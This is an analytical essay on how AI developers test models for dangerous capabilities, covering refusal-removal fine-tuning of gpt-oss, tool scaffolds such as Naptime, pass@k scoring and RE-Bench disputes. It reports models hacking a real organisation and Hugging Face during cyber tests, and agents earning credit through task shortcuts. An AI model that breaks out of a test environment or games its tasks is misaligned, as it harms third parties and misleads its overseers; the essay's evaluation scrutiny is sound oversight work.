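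The case for testing after fine-tuning is less clear for a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers. The usual reason for leaving fine-tuning out is that the test should measure what users will encounter. That reason weakens if the developer sells a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI and Google have done, and no longer applies if someone steals the model.

Fine-tuning also costs much more than using a helpful-only model. Developers can test for every kind of danger with one helpful-only model, but they need separate training data to fine-tune for each. People familiar with such tests told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the developer has to hire outside experts and build special datasets, as well as pay for its own engineers and computing. Goldbach reproduced the newspaper's report in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

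Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate their models' risks if they don't test how much special training could improve a dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific tasks. Adler called that commitment "truly laudable", but he could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether the company was keeping it. He thought the tests were worth the expense and wanted every leading company to do them, but suggested that those unwilling or unable to could make smaller improvements in the meantime.

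Adler claimed only that OpenAI's publications did not show the tests, not that he knew OpenAI had skipped them. A commenter called Daniel was blunter. He recalled that when his team was starting dangerous-capability testing in 2022, almost three years earlier, he had warned that it would be "worse than useless" unless they ended up including fine-tuning, and everyone had agreed that they eventually would.

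Another commenter objected that a model's most capable version does not exist on release day, because people keep building better software around it. The reply under the post accepted this but pointed out that companies sometimes already have a specialised version in house and don't seem to test that one either. This narrower complaint is harder to answer, because the company has already done the expensive training.

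The Financial Times went further than Adler. According to its report, as reproduced by Goldbach, OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for these tests and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same fine-tuning. Adler told the newspaper that "the public deserves to know" if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment.

OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, that it was confident its methods were the best it could do, and that it was transparent about them in its reports. It did not deny the central claim. The lack of a recipe would explain a clumsy test of o1, but not why the company chose an older model, for which there was no recipe either. Better explanations are cost and the shrinking time for safety tests that the newspaper described in the same report.

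### The framework of April 2025

OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy on 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report. In the earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it had said that it meant to ensure it was "testing for any possible worst-case scenarios". The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more exact about whose worst case counts. Tests should approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from the model, given the kind of attacker OpenAI has in mind for each danger. To do that, OpenAI would use:

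- the model's most capable settings;
- a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which might have to be a separate variant;
- the best scaffolds available at the time.

Fine-tuning is mentioned only in a bracketed example of how elicitation effort should depend on how much access attackers are likely to have: "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

OpenAI's updated safety framework made helpful-only testing part of its policy but dropped task-specific fine-tuning for closed models, which are most of the models OpenAI makes. Adler immediately objected that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). On the whole, he was still glad that the company had updated the document, which it hadn't strictly needed to do.

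His objection needs a small qualification. OpenAI also listed "enabling finetuning" among the changes that could bring an existing model back under the framework. If letting customers fine-tune a model makes its earlier assessment out of date, the company has to assess it again. It did not specify that OpenAI itself would then fine-tune the model.

If outside pressure contributed to this revision, it had the opposite effect to the one Adler wanted. Critics had pointed to a gap between OpenAI's promise and its practice, and OpenAI closed the gap by promising less. The newspaper report is unlikely to have caused this, since four days is too short a time to write a policy of this length. OpenAI may also have revised the policy on principle, reasoning that a test should copy what an attacker can do and that few attackers can train a closed model. Whatever the reason, the revision allowed OpenAI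 to skip the expensive test for a closed model without breaking its promise.

### The deliberate misuse of gpt-oss

The new policy required fine-tuning for gpt-oss because OpenAI planned to release the weights. After that, the company could not withdraw the model or add safeguards, and an attacker could train it on anything.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on harmful subjects and a computing budget that could run to seven figures in dollars, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then did what this attacker would do, using OpenAI's own training software to give the larger of the two gpt-oss models two kinds of further training. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

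The first kind of training produced a helpful-only version of the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% while keeping the model's general ability intact. The second kind aimed to make the model better at biology or hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned, using a mixture of public and internal datasets. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. One later test drew on 52 protocols that scientists had used in the laboratory and that could not be found online, so the model could not look up the answers.

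For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Because the model could browse the web, they blocked sites that carried solutions.

The results differed sharply between the two areas. In biology, the training improved many scores, and the model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how but below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. Even with the specialised data, it was worse than experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

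In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In tests on simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The fine-tuned model didn't try its browser in 74% of cases. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too soon, which the hacking training did little to fix.

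Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. This matters for Adler's argument because, if those two steps yield most of what a determined attacker could get, a developer that tests a helpful-only model with a good browser may not be underestimating the model's capabilities by much, and the expensive step of specialised fine-tuning adds little.

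But that conclusion rests on one model, and Wallace and colleagues listed several limits. Their training data was small and uneven, with many cryptography exercises but no real unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biology out of the model's original training data, and restoring it might help an attacker more than any amount of practice. A better-equipped team might have found a larger effect.

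According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI added that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without that training. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's lead, because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models.

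The fine-tuned model was much closer to the High threshold in biology than in cybersecurity. It performed about as well in biology as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, but by then the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Small testing errors could therefore affect whether the fine-tuned model was rated High.

Outside experts reviewed the method before release. Wallace and colleagues thanked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang in particular for their feedback. In the model card, OpenAI listed which of the reviewers' recommendations it had implemented and which it had not adopted.

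This is good evidence that outsiders changed how OpenAI carried out and described the test, but not that they caused OpenAI to do it. OpenAI had invited these reviewers to comment on work already under way, and it attributed that work to its "longstanding views" that tests of an open model should include the ways a malicious party could modify it. Adler's complaint and the newspaper report may have encouraged the company to test thoroughly and in public, but the decision to release the weights is enough to explain why it ran the test.

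### Closed models after gpt-oss

The gpt-oss tests did not commit OpenAI to testing its closed models the same way. Under the April 2025 framework, testing a helpful-only version with strong settings and a good scaffold is enough for those models. Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of one closed model, o4-mini, but only to compare it with gpt-oss and check whether filtering the biology data had weakened gpt-oss. They found no sign that it had. They reported no attempt to maximise o4-mini's biology capability.

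The framework can't show whether OpenAI has since chosen, on its own initiative, to fine-tune a closed model to increase its dangerous capabilities. Such training could not have changed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks, but it is relevant to Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 could not help with novel biological weapons. Someone who stole that model could train it to overcome the same weaknesses that Anthropic had treated as evidence of its safety.

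## Tools and scaffolds

An attacker who cannot steal or retrain a model can still build a better scaffold around it. Testers who use a weak scaffold may therefore miss capabilities that such an attacker could elicit.

### How a model uses tools to correct a mistake

Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, published a full log of GPT-4 working on one exercise from Meta's CyberSecEval 2. The exercise is a short, flawed program that copies text of any length into a space for 32 characters. To pass, the model must supply an input that crashes the program.

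Under Meta's original method, GPT-4 received the program and had to reply with only the input. It gave four Bs followed by a row of As. A long string is a reasonable first attempt for this kind of flaw, but this one did not fit the program's input format, which is a number, then a second number giving the length of the text, then the text. The program would have read the first four As as a length of over a billion characters and stopped with an error because the text was too short.

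Glazunov and Brand then ran GPT-4 in Project Naptime, their own scaffold. It has a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger that runs the program and shows what happened, and a tool for reporting success. The log runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 called the code browser to read the main function and the parts of the program that it uses. One request matched two items, so the tool returned both names, and GPT-4 repeated the request with the right one.
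2. GPT-4 identified the unsafe copying step. It wrote a Python script that produced a length of 40 followed by 40 As.
3. It ran the program on this input in the debugger. The program did not crash, and the debugger returned the error "couldn't read string".
4. GPT-4 worked out from the error that the program had read some of the As as a length, and that a valid number had to come first.
5. It added the number and ran the program again. The program crashed, and GPT-4 reported that it had finished.

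GPT-4's first input in Naptime failed for the same reason as its answer under Meta's method. GPT-4 then solved the exercise because it could write out its reasoning, read the error message and correct the input. Under Meta's method, testers would have recorded the first mistake as the model's final result.

### Meta's cyber tests and the outside rerun

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) reported that no model did very well on the exercises and that most scored zero on buffer overflows, flaws in which too much data spills into neighbouring memory. From these results it drew the broad conclusion that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

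The exercises had real strengths. Bhatt and colleagues generated the programs at random, so models could not have memorised the answers, and made sure each program had a solution. They needed replies in a fixed format that a computer could grade, and used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because the older model did not support that format. But the format had room only for the answer, not the reasoning. They wanted the tests to suit any system, whatever software surrounded the model, yet they based their conclusion about language models on the barest possible system.

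Two months later, Glazunov and Brand reran two groups of the exercises. They first used Meta's original prompt, to check that they could reproduce the published scores, and then used Naptime, with up to 16 steps per attempt. In the buffer overflow group, a model gets half a point on an exercise for overwriting the target value and a full point for overwriting it with the right number.

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
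|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

With one attempt in each set-up, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% under Meta's prompt and 71% in Naptime. Critics usually describe the gain as a rise from 5% to 100%, which compares Meta's published average with the best of ten attempts in Naptime. Extra attempts alone would not have produced the gain. Under Meta's prompt, twenty attempts yielded only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 50%.

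The scaffold barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can reliably chain several tools together. Part of Gemini 1.5 Flash's problem was that Naptime's prompt, following Meta's, didn't explain that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. So even the rerun had initially understated Flash's ability, which they discovered by reading its logs.

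The second group of exercises, on more advanced memory errors, is weaker evidence for scaffolds. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.36. But Glazunov and Brand had also added a program that detects memory errors which might otherwise go unnoticed, and Meta's prompt scored 0.32 with that change alone. Most of the gain therefore came from better detection of successes. Some exercises also had an unintended easy solution, and removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score in Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55.

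Glazunov and Brand wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work, and they did not claim that the models of 2024 were dangerous. The exercises always contain a flaw, and it is always clear where to send the input, whereas much of the skill in real research is finding the right place to look. The rerun therefore weakened Meta's evidence more than its conclusion about the models of that spring. But the conclusion did not hold for long. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that by October, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the same day.

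### Meta's response in CyberSecEval 3

Meta published its next set of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, in July 2024, a month after the rerun. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) cited Naptime as showing that tools and scaffolding can improve results. They still tested for exploitable flaws with a single prompt and no tools, as before, and wrote that they planned to explore Naptime's approach in future work. They listed the missing tools and simple agent design as limitations in their summary of the tests.

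The method changed in one respect, with a new simulated ransomware attack in which Llama 3 could generate Linux commands, run them on an attack machine and use each result to choose the next command. In 85 runs, it found open ports and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried prompting the model to reason step by step, and that attackers might get better results with improved prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework. They still judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities".

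That judgement may have been right. Wan and colleagues also had 62 Meta employees attempt hacking challenges, first without Llama 3 and then with it. The employees supplied the tools and persistence that the model lacked, yet Llama 3 gave them no statistically significant advantage. But Meta was releasing the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, so anyone could later build the scaffold that Meta had left for future work.

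Meta's citation of Naptime is unusually direct evidence that the people who wrote the tests had seen outside criticism, even though they did not yet act on it. A month was probably too little time to rebuild the tests before a launch, but enough to add a caveat to the conclusion.

Meta deserves credit for publishing the tests, which made the rerun possible. Outsiders can't run a developer's private exercises in a better scaffold to show what the original testing missed.

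### Failures caused by the test set-up

METR ran into the same difficulty from the other side when it tested an early checkpoint of o1. According to the results that OpenAI included in the o1 card, the model at first appeared to do worse than a public model on METR's tasks. METR then adapted its scaffold, in part by having o1 choose among six options at each step. In the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in METR's simple scaffold. (The comparison favoured o1, since METR gave Claude no such help.)

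Even after this work, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious, meaning that something other than a lack of ability caused them. One common cause was incorrect use of the tools.

A formatting error can easily produce such a failure. Suppose a scaffold runs only commands enclosed in a particular pair of marks. The model writes the correct command but uses a different pair, which it learned in training. The scaffold runs nothing, the model runs out of turns, and the tester records a failure. A missing tool can have the same effect. If an exercise requires exact arithmetic on long binary numbers, a model without a calculator or interpreter may understand the flaw and still get the input wrong.

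Spurious failures make a score much harder to interpret. If a model fails 50 tasks out of 100 and 35 of those failures are spurious, the tester knows only that its true score is between 50 and 85, because the model might have failed some of those 35 tasks anyway.

METR could not easily fix the problem because it did not know which formats OpenAI had trained o1 to use for calling tools. OpenAI could easily have shared this information. For its own cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave o1 the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking software, and let it debug its work repeatedly. OpenAI published no estimate of spurious failures for those tests. It noted that o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly, which could describe either a weak hacker or a capable one struggling with its tools.

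### What developers disclose about their scaffolds

In the spring of 2025, an outside reviewer of several companies' cards complained that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro barely mentioned elicitation. Google disclosed that it had barred internet access during capture-the-flag exercises for security reasons, but it did not mention other tools. The model solved four of the twelve hardest challenges, enough to trigger Google's early warning for cybersecurity. The reviewer expected that it would do much better with a stronger scaffold. (Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.)

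The reviewer had no test results to support this expectation, but it was plausible because Google researchers had built Naptime and Google DeepMind had worked on Big Sleep with Project Zero. Google therefore had people who knew how much a scaffold could add, but readers of the Gemini card could not tell whether the testers had used a comparable one. Google DeepMind did not mention this complaint when it promised fuller information with Gemini 3 Pro that November.

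Meta's disclosure had improved by 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April of that year, has an appendix of about seven pages on test configurations, scaffolds and prompts, including the prompts for cyber agents. Another appendix covers how often the cyber tests ended in refusals or errors. Muse Spark could use tools, and Meta tested it as an agent acting over many steps, whereas CyberSecEval 2 had tested a model that could only answer.

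Meta's comparisons of Muse Spark with other companies' models are harder to interpret. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, on the first attempt. Meta compared this with the 93.0% that Anthropic's card reports for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers only 37 of the exercises. The gap could reflect a weaker model, a weaker scaffold or both. This mattered because Meta based its rating of Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower partly on the model's limited ability as an agent.

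Meta could have separated the two explanations by running Muse Spark in a strong public scaffold. Critics had asked for such comparisons in September 2024. OpenAI published one that month in its o1-preview system card, which reported the model's score on a coding benchmark using Agentless, then the best public scaffold for that benchmark.

By July, the successor model had nearly closed the gap. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta reported a Cybench score of 92.9% and said it could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards. It said it aimed for "maximum elicitation" and was testing with the new form of access in mind, since customers could now put Muse Spark 1.1 into their own scaffolds. For comparisons, Meta generally ran rival models itself through their public interfaces.

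Meta also said in that report that it removed refusals and occasional errors from the results before scoring. This prevents some spurious failures from lowering the score, but readers need to know how many runs Meta removed. The appendix on scaffolds is less than a page long because Meta reused the earlier methodology and described only the differences, so readers need both reports to learn how it tested the newer model.

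The change at Meta matches both the criticism and the plan that Wan and colleagues had announced. But it came almost two years later, when Meta had other reasons to test its models as agents. Meta had built Muse Spark to use tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published scores on some of the same agent tests. In April, Meta offered the model only inside its assistant, Meta AI. It gained another reason in July, when it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could run the model in their own scaffolds. Naptime may have helped convince Meta, but neither report is evidence that it did.

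### OpenAI's guidance for outside testers

By May 2026, OpenAI was making to outside evaluators many of the points critics had earlier made to developers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explained that many earlier tests had treated models like chatbots, with a tester asking a question and someone judging the model's answer. This approach no longer suits models that use tools and work through long tasks, because the harness, or scaffold, can determine whether an ability appears in the test. OpenAI called avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

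One of its examples was GPT-5.5 hacking simulated networks. A long hacking task produces more text than a model can fit in its context window, so some harnesses use compaction, which keeps the important information as the record grows. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction, so a tester whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model, even with the same tools and tasks.

Scores also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) the test allows. OpenAI cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI advised testers to describe such a score as a lower bound under a stated budget, not as a ceiling on what the model can do.

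Better elicitation can also inflate a score, because a capable agent may find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task. METR first estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that used such shortcuts. Testers therefore need to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

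OpenAI recommended different harnesses for different claims. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and choose a common harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, in advance. METR does this when it estimates the length of tasks each model can complete. To test safeguards, testers should build the strongest credible attack for the type of attacker they are considering.

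Whichever claim they are making, OpenAI wanted evaluators to report, security permitting:

- the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and its safeguards;
- the limits on turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost;
- how they chose the harness and how well the test represents the claim;
- how they checked for shortcuts, refusals, broken tasks and answers that the model could have found online.

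OpenAI also asked anyone measuring its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and said it was giving evaluators specific advice on elicitation. The request closely fits the difficulty METR had with o1, because a tester who uses Codex doesn't have to guess how the model is set up to call its tools. It came almost eighteen months later, and OpenAI did not credit METR with the idea. But OpenAI cited findings by METR and the UK AI Security Institute to support its advice, which is better evidence of outside influence than the timing alone.

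The guidance suits OpenAI's interests in some respects. Codex is an OpenAI product, and other developers' models may do worse when run in it for comparison than in software built for them. OpenAI also warned that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate a danger. That is true, but it also gives a company a way to dispute an unwelcome result. More importantly, the guidance is for outsiders' reports and does not commit OpenAI to publishing the same details in its own system cards, where readers need them just as much.

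### Internet access and the incidents of 2026

Developers have two good reasons to withhold internet access from a model during a hacking test. The model might look up the solution, in which case the score would measure searching instead of hacking. It might also attack a real system. Good elicitation makes such an attack more dangerous, because the model does not refuse and has hacking tools, a target and plenty of time.

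In the summer of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public internet during a cyber test and compromised a real organisation, as US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August. According to reports cited in the letter, the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise and had internet access because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during another cyber test only weeks earlier.

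Critics had spent two years asking developers to test with fewer safeguards and more tools. Blunt Rochester asked about the risks of doing so, including how Meta decides to authorise reduced safeguards during a test. Outside pressure can now push a developer towards weaker tests as well as stronger ones, and some companies later limited what outside testers could do.

The incident at Meta supports better isolation more than fewer tools. Meta had not meant to give the model internet access, so a rule against it would not have prevented the attack unless someone had also checked that access was blocked. Most of the tools critics asked for do not need the internet. Naptime's code browser, interpreter and debugger all work on an isolated system, and they were enough to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 2% to 71%.

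Some tests are less realistic offline. Browsing accounted for part of the improvement in biology when OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse, and a real attacker can look up documentation for an unfamiliar program. Testers can copy useful documents into the closed system, but not everything an attacker might find. A developer can reasonably bar internet access for safety, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it presents the score as a lower bound and describes the tools the model had.

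The attack also showed that a low score on hard exercises can offer little reassurance. In the July report, Meta reported success rates for Muse Spark 1.1 of 0.5% on CyScenarioBench and 0.8% on ExploitGym, two of its most difficult cyber tests. Less than a month later, the company disclosed that the model had hacked a real organisation without human direction. The target may well have been easier than the exercises, but many of the systems an attacker would choose are also easier.

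## How many attempts count

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how many attempts the testers allowed and how they combined the results. Meta reported a success rate of only 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 on CyScenarioBench, but a model with a 0.5% chance of completing a particular attack on each attempt would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

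For a single task, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Pass@10 can be calculated from the one-attempt success rate on a single task, but not from an average over many tasks. Suppose a model scores 10% on a hundred tasks with one attempt at each. If it has a 10% chance on every task, its pass@10 is about 65%. If it always solves the same ten tasks and never the other ninety, its pass@10 is still 10%. Testers have to make the extra attempts to find out which is true.

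They also have to estimate the chance of success from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to divide successes by runs and put the result into the formula above. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. They instead ran each task n times, counted the c successes, and worked out how often a random choice of k runs from those n would include at least one success:

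pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 runs, 2 successes and k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the runs, and 43,758 of them include neither success. The estimate is 1 − 43,758/184,756, or about 76%. The obvious method gives 65% for the same runs and is too low on average. The better formula is right on average, though any one estimate from 20 runs can still be well off. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

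The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against breaking the first assumption by using the number of checks on a single program as n, since those checks all test the same attempt.

Safety arguments often rely on a model never succeeding, but a few failures are weak evidence of that. A model with a true success rate of 53% will fail four times in a row about 5% of the time, so four straight failures rule out only rates above about 53% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above about 10% takes 30 straight failures, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

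### When extra attempts match real use

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early coding model from OpenAI, on their set of programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt, and with 100 attempts it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%. Most of that gain depended on being able to recognise a correct program. When they chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, without checking the answers, the score was only 44.5%.

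A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, because a successful break-in is obvious. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic noted that attacks on web applications leave more room for error than other kinds, since an attacker can test them locally and failure has few consequences. A high pass@k describes that danger fairly. It overstates the danger when each failure raises an alarm, and Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere in the card that real systems resist repeated break-in attempts. It also overstates what a novice could do with ten plans for growing a virus if only one is right and testing each takes weeks of laboratory work.

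Testers can also understate a model's capability if they run many attempts with the wrong settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

### RE-Bench and Anthropic's score of 0.24

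RE-Bench is METR's set of seven AI research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person several hours. In one task, the model has to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster, without changing the script's result. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on that family of models, explains the scoring in detail. The model starts with a valid but poor solution, which scores 0, and a good solution by the task's author scores 1. If the starting solution measures 20 and the author's measures 80, a model that reaches 50 scores 0.5, and one that reaches 95 scores 1.25.

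METR's method also allows for repeated attempts. Google followed it by giving the model 32 hours per task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and using the best run as the score. To measure the role of luck, Google made more runs than it needed (64 short ones and 24 long ones), repeatedly drew a random set of the required size, and recorded the best score in each set. Taking the best run is reasonable because the model normally has access to its score and could select its best run. On the one task where the score is hidden, Google averaged the runs.

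Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card in February 2025 and reported an average score of 0.2386. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compared this with two scores for the previous Sonnet on the same four tasks: 0.21 from Anthropic and 0.51 from METR. The gap between the two testers' scores was about ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from one Sonnet to the next.

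Anthropic had warned in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in internal infrastructure. It aimed to reduce these differences in a future release but did not describe them. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He acknowledged that there might be a good reason for this, but thought Anthropic should explain it.

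A difference in scoring could account for the whole gap, so both figures could be right even if the model behaved identically in both tests. Anthropic called its figure an average, while METR's method takes the best of many runs. Suppose the older Sonnet scored 0.6 on 30% of its runs and 0.04 on the rest. Its average would be 0.21, but its best score in five runs would average 0.51.

Other patterns of scores would rule this explanation out. If the runs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.42, the average would still be 0.21, but no number of attempts would produce 0.51. In that case, METR must have got more out of the model, perhaps with a better scaffold. Readers would need the individual scores to tell which happened. Anthropic's chart shows only the middle half of the runs that did not fail, so it leaves out the best quarter, which matters most here.

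Small samples also made the comparison harder. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had run one task only four times although the results varied widely, and four runs are too few to estimate the best of sixteen. METR's results have this weakness too, to some degree. A commenter under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* agreed that the low sample size is a reason for caution about RE-Bench totals.

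The gap probably did not affect Anthropic's conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The only comparison Anthropic gave for RE-Bench was an expert's score of 1, and METR's 0.51 for the older model was also well below that. But because of the gap, readers could not use Anthropic's RE-Bench result to judge how capable the model was.

### One success in ten

According to a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic had once planned to use a more lenient standard, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that passes a task 10% of the time can probably be improved easily until it passes much more often.

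By February 2025, Anthropic was scoring coding tasks differently, by averaging results over repeated attempts. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42 of the hardest problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, and set the threshold for concern at an average pass rate above 50%. Over 20 attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 problems, or 23%.

Under the earlier rule, the same model could have scored anywhere from 23%, if it always solved the same problems, to 93%, if it had an equal chance of solving each one. The choice of rule could have determined whether the model reached a 50% mark, though Anthropic might well have set a higher mark for a more generous rule.

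Anthropic's later rule suits the question of whether the model could reliably do most of the two-to-eight-hour tasks of a junior software engineer, because a model that succeeds one time in ten is not reliable. Stein-Perlman objected that people who use a model often get many attempts or can easily pick the best output, so a single attempt understates its usefulness. He made the same complaint about OpenAI's tests of AI research ability. His argument is strongest for work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and weaker for research where most of the work is judging the result.

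The stronger argument against the change is one Anthropic itself made earlier, that a developer wanting warning before a model becomes reliable should count rare successes, even if they have no practical use yet.

Anthropic still counted attempts in cybersecurity. According to the same card, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts at most of the hacking challenges. It would move on to the hardest challenges if the model solved medium-difficulty ones within 30 attempts in three categories, or if experts judged that the model would make unskilled attackers significantly more capable. The model solved none of the four challenges in one of the required categories, attacking networks of several machines.

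Another result in the card shows that even 30 trials can be too few to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's data deduplication task asks the model to write a program that removes near-identical entries from a file. Anthropic's threshold for concern was a 20% success rate, and the model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%. Anthropic fairly described this as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time.

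### Google's score of 0.15, later 0.73

The dispute over Google DeepMind's RE-Bench result is easier to resolve, because the company explained why it changed the figure. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later about 0.72, after allowing for multiple attempts. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the second figure as 0.73. Google wrote in an update note that it had corrected the result and "recalculated using METR’s methodology".

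Both figures are for the March version of the model, and Google described a recalculation rather than a new test. The change in scoring alone apparently raised the score almost fivefold. METR's score for the older Sonnet was only about two and a half times Anthropic's, so a difference in scoring could easily account for that gap too, though this does not prove that it did.

Google corrected the number but left the surrounding text almost unchanged. In the May card, it still put the model's average at roughly 10 to 30% of human expert performance, and still argued that the model's poor median performance made it unlikely to automate or greatly speed up AI research. These statements don't strictly contradict a score of 0.73, since a model's best run can be good even when its typical run is poor, but Google didn't explain in the card how they fit together.

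Google gave most of the explanation in the later technical report, where it also changed its argument. It reported that the best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, so it could no longer argue that the model was far behind people. Instead, it explained that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to catch up with people especially early on RE-Bench tasks, since they are short and need little background knowledge.

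This argument is reasonable, and perhaps better than the first. But Google described the threshold only as a particular average score and gave no number. Readers could see that the model had come much closer to human performance than the original card suggested, but not how close it had come to triggering the alert. In the results table of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google gave no RE-Bench score either, and wrote that the new model did better than its predecessors but was still substantially below the threshold.

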